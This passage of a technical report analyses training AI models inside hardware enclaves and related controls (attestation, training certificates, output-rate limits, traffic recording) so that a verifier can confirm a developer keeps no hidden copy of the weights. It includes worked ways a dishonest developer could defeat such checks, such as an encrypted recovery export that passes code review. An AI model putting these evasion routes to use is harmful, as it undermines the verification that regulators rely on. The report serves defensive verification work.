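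Both explanations can be right, for messages of different sizes. Suppose that each exchange takes an extra 12 microseconds and that large transfers also lose 11% of their speed, as Verma and Drean measured on Blackwell. At a starting speed of 185 gigabytes per second, the two effects add equal time to a message of about 18 megabytes. The fixed delay adds more time to smaller messages, and the lost speed adds more to larger ones. In pretraining, a sequence of 4,096 tokens with 8,192 two-byte numbers per token produces a 67-megabyte message, so the lost speed adds more time. The fixed delay adds more when a model generates text one token at a time, because the messages are tiny.

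The FP8 result doesn't fit the first explanation well. Confidential mode added 1.85 seconds to the ordinary step and 3.5 seconds to the FP8 step. Asad and Grunseid reason that FP8 shortens the arithmetic but not the exchanges, so encrypted traffic takes up more of the step. But their FP8 step was slightly longer than the ordinary one even with confidential mode off, and FP8 did not increase the traffic. FP8 training needs many small operations to rescale its numbers, so slower commands may account for much of the difference.

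A third source of overhead is the loss of multicast, a feature that lets the switches between accelerators do some of the adding. With multicast, each accelerator sends its numbers to the switch once and gets the total back. Blackwell's switches are outside the protected area and receive only encrypted data, which they cannot add, so confidential mode turns multicast off. The accelerators must then pass the numbers among themselves and add them, which takes bandwidth and computing power away from training.

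Verma and Drean think the loss of multicast is one reason Blackwell's multi-accelerator penalty is larger than that of Hopper, where the switches are trusted. However, NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025 list the multicast commands as unsupported in Hopper's eight-accelerator mode too. Unless later software restored them, the loss affects both generations. Turning multicast off in the ordinary run as well would show how much of the penalty comes from losing it.

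How to reduce the penalty depends on its cause. If the cause is a firmware delay, NVIDIA could reduce it with an update, and developers can limit its effect by sending fewer, larger messages. Restoring multicast on Blackwell would be harder, because the switches would need access to plaintext, and anyone relying on the enclave would then have to trust the switches too.

### The cost for the example run

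If the one-machine results applied to the whole cluster, 13% longer steps would turn the example run's 90 days into about 102. A 21% loss of throughput would turn them into about 114:

90 × 1.13 ≈ 102 days

90 / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 114 days

This extrapolates from one machine to 128 and leaves out the extra overhead of traffic between machines. By this estimate, the developer needs another 290,000 to 590,000 accelerator-hours, which would cost $0.6 million to $1.2 million at $2 per hour, or $3.2 million to $6.5 million at $11 per hour. To still finish in 90 days, the developer would need about 1,160 to 1,300 accelerators instead of 1,024, assuming the extra ones were as productive as the rest.

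The 20 days of reinforcement learning need separate treatment because half the cluster spends them running the model rather than training it. When running a model, the slowdown from confidential mode depends heavily on the software. Asad and Grunseid found that well-configured systems lost 1% to 3% of their throughput, while standard ones lost 30% to 40%. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports losses of 1% to 7.5% on B300s with software adapted to confidential mode.

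Much of the difference comes from a small copy that sends each token's result from the accelerator back to the processor. Normally the processor prepares the next step during this copy, but in confidential mode it has to wait for the copy to finish. The adapted software runs the copy in a separate thread so that the main program can continue.

If the rollout machines limit the speed of reinforcement learning, a 3% loss extends the 20 days to 21, and a 35% loss extends them to 31. The 11 extra days in the second case are more than the 9 that a 13% penalty adds to the whole of pretraining. A developer should therefore fix its rollout software before trying to recover the last few per cent in pretraining.

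### Checkpoints and restarts

To save a 14 TB checkpoint, each of the 1,024 accelerators has to send about 14 GB to its processor. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second for such copies in confidential mode, so this takes 1.4 seconds:

14,000 GB / 1,024 / 10 GB per second ≈ 1.4 seconds

In ordinary mode it would take about a quarter of a second. Sealing the checkpoint would add about a second, since one processor core can encrypt about 14 GB per second and eight cores would share the 110 GB on each machine. If the developer saves every 30 minutes, the two steps together take up less than 0.2% of the time, even if training has to pause for both. Writing the files to storage takes longer, but training can continue while that happens.

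Saving at every step, as ByteDance does, would slow training more. If a step lasts 20 seconds, the copy alone adds 7%. Developers can shorten the copy by dividing it among several processes. Asad and Grunseid saw no gain from adding threads within one process, but Yin and Wang reached 34 to 40 GB per second with several processes, because each process gets its own secure channel to the accelerator. At that speed, the copy takes about 0.4 seconds.

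Restart time also depends on the software. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load a model of about 60 GB into a B300 in confidential mode with standard software, and 8.4 seconds with their best version, which used several secure channels prepared in advance. At the slower rate, loading 14 GB into each accelerator in parallel takes about a minute. Each restart also includes starting the protected virtual machines and passing attestation, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long that takes. The example run starts about 250 times, so each extra minute per start adds about four hours.

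### Training across many machines

The largest unknown is network overhead. Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between accelerators and network cards, so data for other machines has to take the same encrypted path as checkpoints, at about 10 GB per second.

None of the published tests measures the effect on training. Asad and Grunseid excluded transfers between machines, Verma and Drean used at most eight accelerators, and Yin and Wang left larger networks to future work. Lee and colleagues expect encryption by the processor to become the main bottleneck once training extends beyond one machine, but they did not test this.

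By a rough calculation, each accelerator sends and receives about 14 GB of new weights after every step of the example run. Combining the gradients requires about as much again, for a total of about 27 GB in each direction. With direct access to a 400-gigabit network card, the accelerator could exchange this in about 0.55 seconds. At 10 GB per second, the exchange would take 2.7 seconds if both directions can run at once and 5.5 seconds if they cannot.

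| Length of an ordinary step | Extra time if both directions run at once | Extra time if they take turns |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 11% | 25% |
| 60 seconds | 4% | 8% |

With 20-second steps, adding this to the one-machine penalties would lengthen the run to about 112–136 days. The estimate assumes that training stops during the exchange. In practice, some of the exchange can overlap with arithmetic, though less than usual, because copies meant to run in the background make the processor wait, as Yin and Wang found. Using several processes would also help. But the estimate leaves out the time to encrypt data for the network and any traffic between machines during a step. A mixture-of-experts model could slow down the most, because it may send tokens to experts on other machines in every layer, and the next layer cannot start until the results return.

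A configuration mistake could slow training far more. When Yin and Wang disabled the fast links between accelerators, the communication software fell back to a path that carried about 10 megabytes per second. At that speed, transferring 27 GB would add 45 minutes to each step. This happened inside one machine and is little evidence of how a properly configured network would perform, but it is a reason for a developer to test the complete cluster before committing to a 90-day run.

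Developers can reduce network traffic per token by processing more text before each update, since each update moves the same amount of weight and gradient data. Doubling the text per update roughly halves the share of training time spent on network transfers. Beyond a certain point, though, larger batches make each token less useful for training.

NVIDIA's newest hardware, the 72-accelerator Vera Rubin rack, should help. NVIDIA claims near-native speed for it but has not published a training result, and the benchmark it cites measured inference on Blackwell. NVIDIA says the racks are now in full production. They connect to each other over InfiniBand or Ethernet, so a cluster of several racks still depends on an ordinary network. NVIDIA also claims that Rubin can train a model with a quarter as many accelerators as Blackwell. If that held for the example run, it would need 256 accelerators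 in four racks instead of 1,024 in 15.

The most useful missing experiment would be to train the same model on two, four and eight machines, with confidential mode on and off, and publish the step times. If the slowdown levelled off after the second machine, the estimates above would be reasonable. If it kept rising, a cluster of 128 machines might be impractical until the network card can join the enclave through TDISP.

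### Debugging without the usual tools

Engineers tune a training run with a profiler, which records how long each operation takes. Confidential mode restricts what the profiler can record. Asad and Grunseid could run NVIDIA's Nsight Systems, but it recorded nothing from inside the accelerator. The standard timers are also unreliable and can return negative durations. Engineers can still time whole steps, monitor the work done on the processor, or read a separate clock on the accelerator.

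The unreliable timers can slow training as well as debugging. Some programs time several versions of an operation at startup and keep the fastest. If the timings are wrong, they may choose a slow version with no visible sign of a problem.

Such problems are hard to spot. In an early run, Asad and Grunseid mistakenly measured a 16% penalty for work whose true penalty was 2%. A previous job had left the accelerator in a bad state where it appeared fully busy but ran slowly, and rebooting fixed it. Because all the accelerators in a cluster wait for the slowest one, a single accelerator left in that state when a run restarts could slow the entire run.

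A developer can do much of its performance tuning on an ordinary machine with random weights, since the speed of most operations doesn't depend on the values they process. This works less well for mixture-of-experts models, where the weights affect how much work each expert does. An ordinary machine also can't reproduce the problems that confidential mode causes.

Faults in the learning process are harder to diagnose. If the loss suddenly rises on day 50, engineers will want to look at the weights and gradients, which the approved program should not release. They can build summaries into the program in advance, such as the average size of each layer's gradients, but an unexpected fault may need a new diagnostic and therefore a new approved image. If 100 of the run's 250 starts used new code and each approval took an hour, the cluster would be idle for about four days. These delays could take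 more cluster time than all the checkpoints, but a developer could avoid most of them by having approvers on call.

### Accelerators without a confidential mode

All these figures assume NVIDIA accelerators. elsiejang1 surveyed the chips that American AI developers use and found that only NVIDIA's appeared to have confidential computing built in. A Google representative confirmed in October 2025 that the company's TPUs did not support it, and said that Google might schedule it if more customers asked. Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips have no equivalent either. AMD's Instinct accelerators can connect to a protected virtual machine through AMD's version of TDISP, but they have no enclave of their own, so the protection depends on the processor and the link.

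This affects some of the largest developers. Anthropic uses Trainium and TPUs as well as NVIDIA GPUs, and OpenAI has ordered chips from Broadcom and AMD. A developer that planned to train on TPUs would have to find 2.2 million accelerator-hours on different hardware and adapt its training software, which could cost much more than a 13% slowdown. Moving only part of the run to that hardware would not help, because every machine that holds weights needs protection.

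A developer that already owns NVIDIA hardware may still be unable to use it for enclave training. In August 2025, Hopper's eight-accelerator mode worked only on air-cooled machines of one standard design. NVIDIA's design for confidential containers also requires every accelerator on a machine to be in confidential mode, so the developer cannot reserve a few for ordinary work.

An agreement between the United States and China would need suitable hardware on both sides. NVIDIA's list of supported chips includes the H800 and H20, which it designed for the Chinese market, but the list covers the mode that gives each protected virtual machine a single accelerator. For Huawei's Ascend chips, the closest published equivalent is a research design by Dhar and colleagues, which they tested only for running models, not training them. A Chinese developer that trains on Ascend would therefore currently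 have no tested way to do so inside an enclave.

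## Whether an outside verifier can rely on enclave training

Commercial enclaves protect customers from the company that runs their machines. *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft by the US research organisation MITRE, therefore assumes the adversary is an insider at the cloud company, another customer on the same machine, or a malicious insider on the customer's own side.

A developer that has agreed to keep no copy of the weights may also own the data centre, write the training program and run the key service. The enclave then protects the developer's program from the developer's own administrators. This helps against one dishonest administrator, but it does not stop the company from keeping a copy if its management wants one.

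The threat models of commercial designs also largely exclude physical attacks by whoever holds the machine. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), the technology depends partly on the data centre's physical security. A customer may trust a cloud company's guards, but a verifier has less reason to trust guards who work for the developer. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that the attestation contains no information about who operates the machine, so a verifier can't use it to find out whose guards protect the hardware.

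### What attestation establishes

ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency, describes a typical attestation report. It contains a hash of the loaded software, the processor model, the firmware version, an identifier that the manufacturer gave the chip, and a signature. A verifier can check it in four steps:

1. Follow the signature back to the manufacturer's published key, to confirm that a genuine chip signed the report.
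2. Look up the chip and its firmware on the approved list.
3. Check the settings, such as whether full confidential mode is on.
4. Compare the software's hash with the expected value.

The hash identifies a program but does not show what the program does. To find out, the verifier needs the source code, and has to build the software from it and check that the hashes match. Even then, ANSSI warns, cloud companies often add their own start-up software to a protected virtual machine, and the report may not cover all of it.

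In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used attestation to prove that an AI agent's answers had passed through a particular safety filter. The checks caught all 210 simulated attacks, which altered the filter, the attestation or the answer. But one of the filters recognised only 54% of unsafe content, so proving that the filter had run did not prove that the answers were safe.

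Attestation can also cover training. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a working prototype, built on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, that measures the training data, the operation and the resulting model, and signs the measurements. The prototype added less than 11% to the running time of common operations. It proves how a model was made but does not keep the model inside the enclave, because whoever requested the training receives the output. A developer could therefore obtain both a genuine certificate and the plaintext weights.

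### What the verifier still has to show

A valid attestation therefore leaves the verifier with four things to establish:

- The approved code has no way to export plaintext weights.
- The developer never holds a usable key.
- The whole run took place inside the enclave.
- Nobody trained the same model elsewhere in parallel.

Looking for exports means reading the training code, which the developer may guard almost as closely as the weights. The software underneath that code is also large, with millions of lines in the Linux operating system alone. Size limits on readable output make this review less critical if something outside the developer's code enforces them. If the logs and test answers from all 120 days of the example run come to 1 GB, they can hide at most 0.2% of the 0.56 TB compressed model. Sealed checkpoints have to be large, so the limits can't apply to them, and their security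 depends entirely on who can open them.

The main key must therefore stay in attested hardware, and the verifier has to approve every program that receives it. The developer could also get the key through the recovery shares. If any three of the five shares restore the key, and the developer holds two, the verifier two and a neutral party one, the developer needs only the neutral party's help. Requiring shares from both the developer and the verifier would prevent this, but the verifier could then make the model unrecoverable by refusing to cooperate after a failure, and few developers would accept that.

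Nobody has much experience with such arrangements. In a related idea, a training run starts only when several parties have signed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates this idea as speculative. No prototype exists, and it is unclear what should happen if one party does not respond.

The verifier can check that the whole run took place inside the enclave by linking its roughly 250 sessions together. Each session after the first opens a sealed checkpoint, and every session ends by sealing a new one. If the enclave signs the hashes of both, the verifier can check that each session started from a checkpoint that an earlier session produced, back to the random weights of day 1. The chain also has to continue through testing to the locked file of day 121. If a session starts from an unknown file, some of the training happened where the verifier could not see it.

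But a verifier cannot use even a perfect chain to learn what happened on other machines. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that enclaves make records of a computation harder to falsify but do not stop a developer from running other software outside enclaves. The developer has the code and data, so it could train a second model on ordinary machines.

That would be expensive because the developer would have to repeat the whole run instead of copying a file. If enclave training works, its main benefit to a verifier is that the verifier can look for hidden chips instead of a hidden file, and chips are much harder to conceal.

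### A run that passes every check and leaves a copy

Suppose the example run takes place entirely inside enclaves, on chips that nobody has tampered with. The developer worries about losing the main key, so its training program includes a recovery function. At the end of pretraining and again at the end of reinforcement learning, the program encrypts the weights to a recovery public key and writes them to storage. The developer created the recovery key pair on an ordinary computer and kept the private key.

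The inspectors read the code and look for any place where it writes unencrypted weights to a disk or network. They find none, because the recovery function encrypts its files. They approve the image and record its hash.

Every later check succeeds. All 1,024 accelerators are genuine and in full confidential mode. Each machine loads the approved image, the key service releases the main key only to that image, and the chain of sessions has no gaps. On day 121 the conversion program locks the model to the approved chips, and the inspectors watch the key service destroy the main key.

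The developer still has the recovery file from day 90 and can use it to run the finished model on any computer. The attestation reports correctly identified a program that the inspectors had approved.

The inspectors asked whether the program encrypted everything it wrote, but they also needed to ask who could decrypt it. They could have found the problem by listing every file the program can write, the key that protects it, and everyone who can obtain that key. The problem is harder to find if the program reads the recovery key from a settings file that the measurement does not cover. The inspectors could then approve harmless code and settings, and the developer could later change the settings without changing the measured hash.

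### Training certificates

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. One relies on hardware-backed workload certificates, which are signed records of what the chips computed and how. A training certificate could show, for example, that a particular model came from particular code and data.

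The certificates depend on secure boot, which prevents a chip from running system software that lacks an approved signature. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) explains that secure boot only requires the chip to protect a public key from being overwritten. To sign certificates, the chip must also keep a private key secret, because anyone who obtained it could forge certificates.

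For a training run, the procedure would be roughly as follows:

1. The developer loads its program and declares that it is for training. It also declares where in memory the weights and training data will be.
2. The approved system software, which runs underneath the developer's program, checks the declaration against what the chips actually do. In training, for instance, the weights should take part in the exchanges where accelerators add up their results.
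3. The system software signs a certificate of what it found, or of the data it logged.
4. The verifier checks the certificate. If it needs to run tests on the logged data, it can do so inside an enclave, without seeing the developer's secrets.

A dishonest developer might withhold an unfavorable certificate. Baker and colleagues suggest having each chip keep a secure count of the certificates it has produced. If each of the example run's 128 machines signs one certificate per session, the verifier should receive about 32,000. If a machine's count is 251 but the developer has handed over only 250 of its certificates, one is missing.

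The verifier can also add up the computing time on the certificates and compare the total with what the known chips could have done. Suppose the certificates account for 90% of the example cluster's time and the developer attributes the rest to repairs. The missing 10% is 9,216 accelerator-days, enough to train a second model up to day 9. If the developer has 256 hidden accelerators to continue on, that head start exceeds the 7.5-day limit of the verifier considered earlier, so an allowance for repairs can be too generous even when it sounds ordinary.

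Another trick would be to mix chips that produce certificates with chips that don't. The chips could guard against this by exchanging data only with chips that have proved they run the approved system software.

Certificates would expose the recovery file in the example only if they listed every output and the key that protected it. Since a developer could also hide weights in permitted output, the system software has to track what happens inside the cluster. This requires identifying the code, the model and the data when the developer is trying to disguise them, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. A limited version of the certificates already exists as open-source software, but it does not solve this problem.

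### Whether rivals will trust one manufacturer

Attestations and certificates both rely on keys that a manufacturer vouches for. For example, a verifier checking a report from Chantasantitam and colleagues' prototype consults Intel and NVIDIA. A Chinese inspectorate checking an American developer would have to believe that neither company had put a hidden weakness in its chips or given the US government a way to forge reports. American inspectors would have the same worry about Huawei's chips.

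In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, Cankaya argues that rival states will not accept enclave training as a basis for verification, because they are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments". Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya recommends giving up on mutually trusted AI accelerators for now and monitoring the network with devices that each side supplies for itself.

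Chip makers' assumptions support the objection. ANSSI notes that the security of confidential computing depends on the manufacturer being honest, and that vendors explicitly exclude supply-chain attacks, including those by states, from the threats they claim to protect against. Baker and colleagues think the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, partly because of past failures. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies.

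The objection is weaker within one country. An American regulator checking an American developer could reasonably treat NVIDIA as independent of both. But this would not work if the developer made its own chips. If Google added attestation to its TPUs and trained on them, Google would be vouching for evidence about its own training.

One response is to use several suppliers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests giving each FlexHEG device two secure processors, one from each rival bloc, and having the device lock if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor would then not be enough to compromise the device, and neither side would have to trust the other's chip. For sealed checkpoints, it might be simpler to have each processor encrypt the file in turn with its own key, so that both processors are needed to open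 it. Aarne and Petrie estimate that duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from, say, 5% of the total to 10%. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors, although they could put one enclosure inside another.

The two sides could also design the security hardware together and publish the design. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that such devices must be fully open source and auditable before all parties can trust them. Inspectors would then take apart a random sample of finished chips layer by layer and compare them with the published design. Baker and colleagues consider this feasible but demanding. Cankaya is more doubtful, because some alterations are nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

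Sampling works better against widespread sabotage than against a single altered chip. If testers examine a fraction p of all chips and n of them are altered, the chance of examining at least one altered chip is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Aarne and Petrie give the example of testing one chip in 1,000. If 1,000 chips have been altered, the chance of catching at least one is 63%, assuming that the test recognises an altered chip. If only one has been altered, the chance is 0.1%, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that one compromised device may be enough to extract a model.

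They also recommend assigning chips to customers at random, so that a saboteur has to alter many chips to reach a particular cluster. Suppose a factory makes a million chips and 1,024 of them go to the example cluster. To have an even chance of getting an altered chip into the cluster, a saboteur has to alter about 680 chips. Testing one in 1,000 of the factory's chips then has a 49% chance of catching at least one altered chip.

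Random assignment doesn't help if the state that houses a chip alters it after delivery. For that, the verifier needs seals, cameras and inspections that reveal tampering. Ansari argues that this is the right standard to aim for, as in the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, because hardware that no state can break into is unrealistic. Cankaya makes a similar point about states that want to cheat in secret. They should hold back if:

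chance of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If the chance of being caught is 50%, the penalty has to be more than twice the gain to deter cheating. Deterrence is less reassuring for weights than for nuclear material, because inspectors who discover missing uranium may still get it back, but they cannot recall a copied file after finding a broken seal. If a state expects the model to be militarily decisive, there may be no realistic penalty large enough to deter it.

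Most of these replies describe hardware that nobody has built. Ansari thinks enclaves on AI chips need further research before they are good enough for governance. Scher and Thiergart expect that agreeing on trusted hardware could take years of collaboration, but they also think several layers of ordinary security might be enough even if the AI chips were insecure.

The number of chips may be less of an obstacle. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, but an agreement covering only a few protected runs would not require replacing that many. At the same price, the 1,024 accelerators in the example run would cost about $31 million, plus the cost of designing chips that both sides trusted.

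### How long a stolen sealed checkpoint stays safe

Sealing a checkpoint and later destroying its key protects the weights only as long as nobody can break the encryption. A thief who takes a sealed checkpoint today can keep it and open it years later if someone has broken the encryption by then.

An attacker who has a copy of an encrypted checkpoint can read it by breaking either the encryption on the file or the encryption that protects the main key in transit. The training program encrypts the file with a standard cipher such as AES, and the key service normally uses public-key cryptography to send the main key to each machine. Anyone who records one of the run's 32,000 key releases and later breaks the public-key method can obtain the main key and decrypt every checkpoint they have stored. Destroying the key service's copy of the key doesn't prevent this.

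Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports a new AI-assisted attack on a weakened form of AES, which scrambles data in repeated rounds. The weakened form uses fewer rounds than real systems do, so the attack does not affect them.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the algorithms, so a developer cannot tell from the statement whether its sealed checkpoints are at risk. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. On 2 December,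 eight large technology companies had backed the US government's call for everyone to switch as soon as possible (Anthropic, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, 2026).

Switching to post-quantum cryptography protects new checkpoints and new key releases, but not files and recordings that somebody already has. A developer starting a run now should therefore use the post-quantum standards for key releases from the start. It should also limit who can copy sealed checkpoints, even though they are encrypted. Switching may be difficult where the cryptography is built into the chip because, as Ansari notes, replacing it means replacing the hardware.

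Attestation signatures don't have to stay secure for as long as the encryption does. The encryption has to hold for as long as the model is worth having, but an attacker can't use a forged attestation to obtain the main key once the key service has destroyed it.

The developer stores the sealed checkpoints itself. If it is dishonest and belongs to a state that has secretly learned to break the encryption, it can use them as hidden copies of the weights. The verifier can insist on the strongest available encryption and ask the developer to keep few checkpoints, but it has no sure way to confirm that the developer deleted the rest.

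### Thieves, developers and states

| Who might take a copy | What enclave training prevents | What can still go wrong | How far it solves the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief without access to the hardware | Reading weights from the host system, disks or backups | A flaw in the enclave or the approved program, or encryption that fails later | Largely, if the developer sets it up correctly |
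| A dishonest developer | Copying weights with ordinary administrator access | An export in the approved code, control of the keys, or a parallel run | Only if someone independent reviews the code, shares control of the keys and accounts for the developer's chips |
| A dishonest state | The same, if the hardware is sound | All of the above, plus altered chips, pressure on manufacturers and secret code-breaking | Not by itself, though it adds useful evidence to inspections and monitoring |

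## Confining plaintext weights with networks, buildings and split training

A hidden copy of a model is only useful once it reaches hardware that the verifier isn't watching. If the accelerators have no confidential mode, or the verifier doesn't trust it, the developer can leave the weights in plaintext and control everything that leaves the building. The size of the weights makes this easier, since the example model takes up 2 TB, or 0.5 TB at 4 bits per parameter, while a training run has to send out little more than logs and test results.

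### The restricted weight network

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build such a place. Version 0.1, a draft, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI developers and government. The standard is meant to stop the most capable states, which the draft compares to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The group wants developers to be able to reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029.

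The design puts one network inside another. The outer network has no connection to the outside world, but it can link several sites, and most research takes place there. Inside it are restricted weight networks, the only zones where machines may touch the weights of protected models. Training, inference, fine-tuning and any interpretability research that needs the weights all happen in these zones, under four main rules:

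- Each restricted weight network stays within one building and has no direct network link to another.
- Only tested and signed code can run there, so researchers cannot write a few lines and try them out.
- Hardware limits how fast data can leave.
- Anything too large for that limit leaves on encrypted drives that people carry.

The building has no wireless devices and normally no windows, and at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is inside.

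The limit on outgoing data slows an attacker even if nobody notices the theft, whereas a monitoring program has to detect the attack. The limit depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs people need. To save capacity, Thiergart and colleagues suggest summarising results inside the zone, removing a model's reasoning from its answers, or sending out only experiment plans for weaker models to carry out. They have not yet chosen a figure for the limit.

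They also warn that the limit may make it infeasible to spread training across several sites. Cursor's method, which sent new weights to clusters on two continents after every step, would break the rules. Sites could instead do reinforcement learning separately and exchange gradients once a day on physical drives, an alternative they call speculative. A set of two-byte gradients for the example model is 2 TB, so it would fit on one drive. Keeping the copies of the model from drifting apart would be harder, because at 30 minutes per step, each site would take 48 steps between exchanges. The group is still asking whether encrypted long-distance links could be made safe enough to use instead.

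A verifier's more basic objection would be that, under the draft, the developer's own chief security officer or site manager certifies the building. That may be acceptable for keeping out thieves, but a developer that wants a hidden copy could certify a building with a second cable. The draft lists the value of self-certification as an open question. Under an agreement, inspectors would need to examine the cabling, install or seal the device that limits outgoing data, and return to check it.

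### RAND's limits on access and output

RAND's 2024 study suggests actual numbers. From its third security level upwards, even authorised staff cannot simply read the weights. RAND offers three ways for them to work:

1. **Approved interfaces.** Researchers use programs that return text or gradients but never weights. Security staff have to check these programs for indirect leaks. A function that returns one weight at a time will give away the whole model if someone calls it often enough. So will a function that lets researchers choose any loss and returns its value, because they can define the loss as the value of a single weight.
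2. **Limited output.** Researchers can run any code they like, but the results leave slowly, for example at 400 KB an hour.
3. **Isolated rooms.** Researchers can see unlimited output on computers with no outside connections, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

Each full copy needs separate approval from several people, including a senior executive. RAND suggests that at most 20 people should be able to make copies, at most 50 should have access to the isolated rooms, and at most 100 should be able to run their own code with limited output. These rules would disrupt ordinary work because popular debugging and interpretability software gives users the full weights, so it meets none of the three conditions.

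At the fourth level, hardware limits the total output of all connections, for example to 5% of the size of the weights per year. At the fifth, RAND expects training to take place on a completely isolated network. No more than 50 GB a month may leave the network by any route, including drives and paper, and several people must review everything that leaves.

### How long a copy would take to leak

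At 400 KB an hour, copying a 1 TB model would take centuries:

400 KB × 8,760 hours ≈ 3.5 GB per year

1,000 GB / 3.5 GB per year ≈ 285 years

The limit of 400 KB an hour need not slow a researcher who only reads the results. It allows about 890 bits per second, and RAND estimates that people can read no more than about 100 bits per second.

The 285-year estimate is for a single interface. RAND also suggests giving approved researchers 1 GB of output a month each, with a limit of, for example, 50 accounts. Together, these accounts could release 50 GB a month, enough for the 0.5 TB version of the example model in ten months. The yearly total would be 600 GB, or 60% of a 1 TB model, whereas RAND's example of a safe total is less than 1% a year. A thief would struggle to take over all 50 accounts, but a dishonest developer already controls them. A verifier therefore has to add up the output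 allowed through every account and connection.

RAND also recommends assuming in this calculation that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of the model's size in memory, which means 200 GB or less for the example model. An attacker can copy only 4 bits of each weight and still get decent performance. In a mixture-of-experts model, perhaps a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities, and attackers will probably find other shortcuts.

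Models that start from public weights need an even larger allowance. Someone who wanted a copy of Cursor's model could download Kimi K2.5 and steal only the difference between the two, which may compress much better than a complete set of weights.

| Limit on outgoing data | Amount per year | Time to release 0.5 TB | Time to release 200 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 143 years | 57 years |
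| 1% of the 2 TB model per year | 20 GB | 25 years | 10 years |
| 5% of the 2 TB model per year | 100 GB | 5 years | 2 years |
| 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 10 months | 4 months |

The last row includes the limit of 50 GB a month from RAND's fifth and highest security level. For a model of this size, that is looser than the 5% example from the fourth level. The fifth level keeps the fourth level's controls, so the stricter limit would still apply to network connections. But the monthly allowance for drives and documents is too high to protect the example model by itself, because over the 120 days from the start of training to the lock it adds up to 200 GB, the model's whole effective size.

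A verifier can work backwards from the amount it is willing to lose. Suppose it accepts the release of at most 1% of the effective size, or 2 GB, during those 120 days:

2 GB / (120 × 24 hours) ≈ 700 KB per hour

This total is for the whole site. It is enough for training, since the logs and test answers in the earlier example came to 1 GB, but it would not be enough to serve customers, because 700 KB is only about 120,000 words. The model would have to move into the hardware lock, or some other protected system, before public release.

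The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about output limits. Some considered them an extremely useful protection that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Judging by the numbers, both could be right about different kinds of work, since a strict limit is practical for a closed training run but not for a research group that moves checkpoints between sites every day.

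### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing data from the systems that hold its model weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls these controls "preliminary" and gives no rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how long stealing a copy would take. Anthropic expects to lower the limits over time until an attacker would struggle to get the weights out before being noticed. It also found that setting limits required learning how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks.

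An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic says it may eventually need to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

These measures are a reasonable start against theft by criminals or ordinary corporate spies. They were not meant to stop states or sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic placed outside that security level's scope. They also do little to reassure a verifier that suspects Anthropic itself, since the company sets the limits and approves the exceptions. To judge such a limit, a verifier would need to know the total rate, the size of the smallest useful version of the model and every exception. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but this does not mean either company has adopted it.

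### Recording and checking everything that leaves

Limits on outgoing data do not show what the data was. Cankaya, who doubts that rival states will trust any chip maker's enclaves, proposes recording all the traffic and letting a verifier check random samples of it. The system, still a working draft, goes roughly like this:

1. The two sides draw a boundary around a group of machines and allow data to cross it only on monitored links. A simple glass splitter copies the light in each cable, and inspectors from both sides can check under a microscope that it does nothing else.
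2. A small device called a network tap computes hashes of the copied traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The developer keeps the traffic itself and cannot change it later without causing a mismatch.
3. The verifier picks hashes at random, and the developer supplies the matching data to a sealed room inside its own facility.
4. Three sets of computers in the room, trusted by the developer, the verifier and a third party respectively, rerun the declared computation. They check whether it would have produced that data, and release a result only if they agree.

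The last part is the important one for copying. If the declared training program would have produced exactly the bytes that left the building, those bytes cannot contain hidden weights. Otherwise, the developer needs to explain the difference.

Reruns have to match exactly, because a developer could hide data in even small rounding differences. Cankaya argues that exact matches are possible if the developer records details such as the hardware, the software versions and the number of requests processed together.

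The chance of catching a hidden copy depends on how much other traffic there is. The earlier formula for altered chips, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also applies here, where p is the share of the traffic that is false and n is the number of random samples checked.

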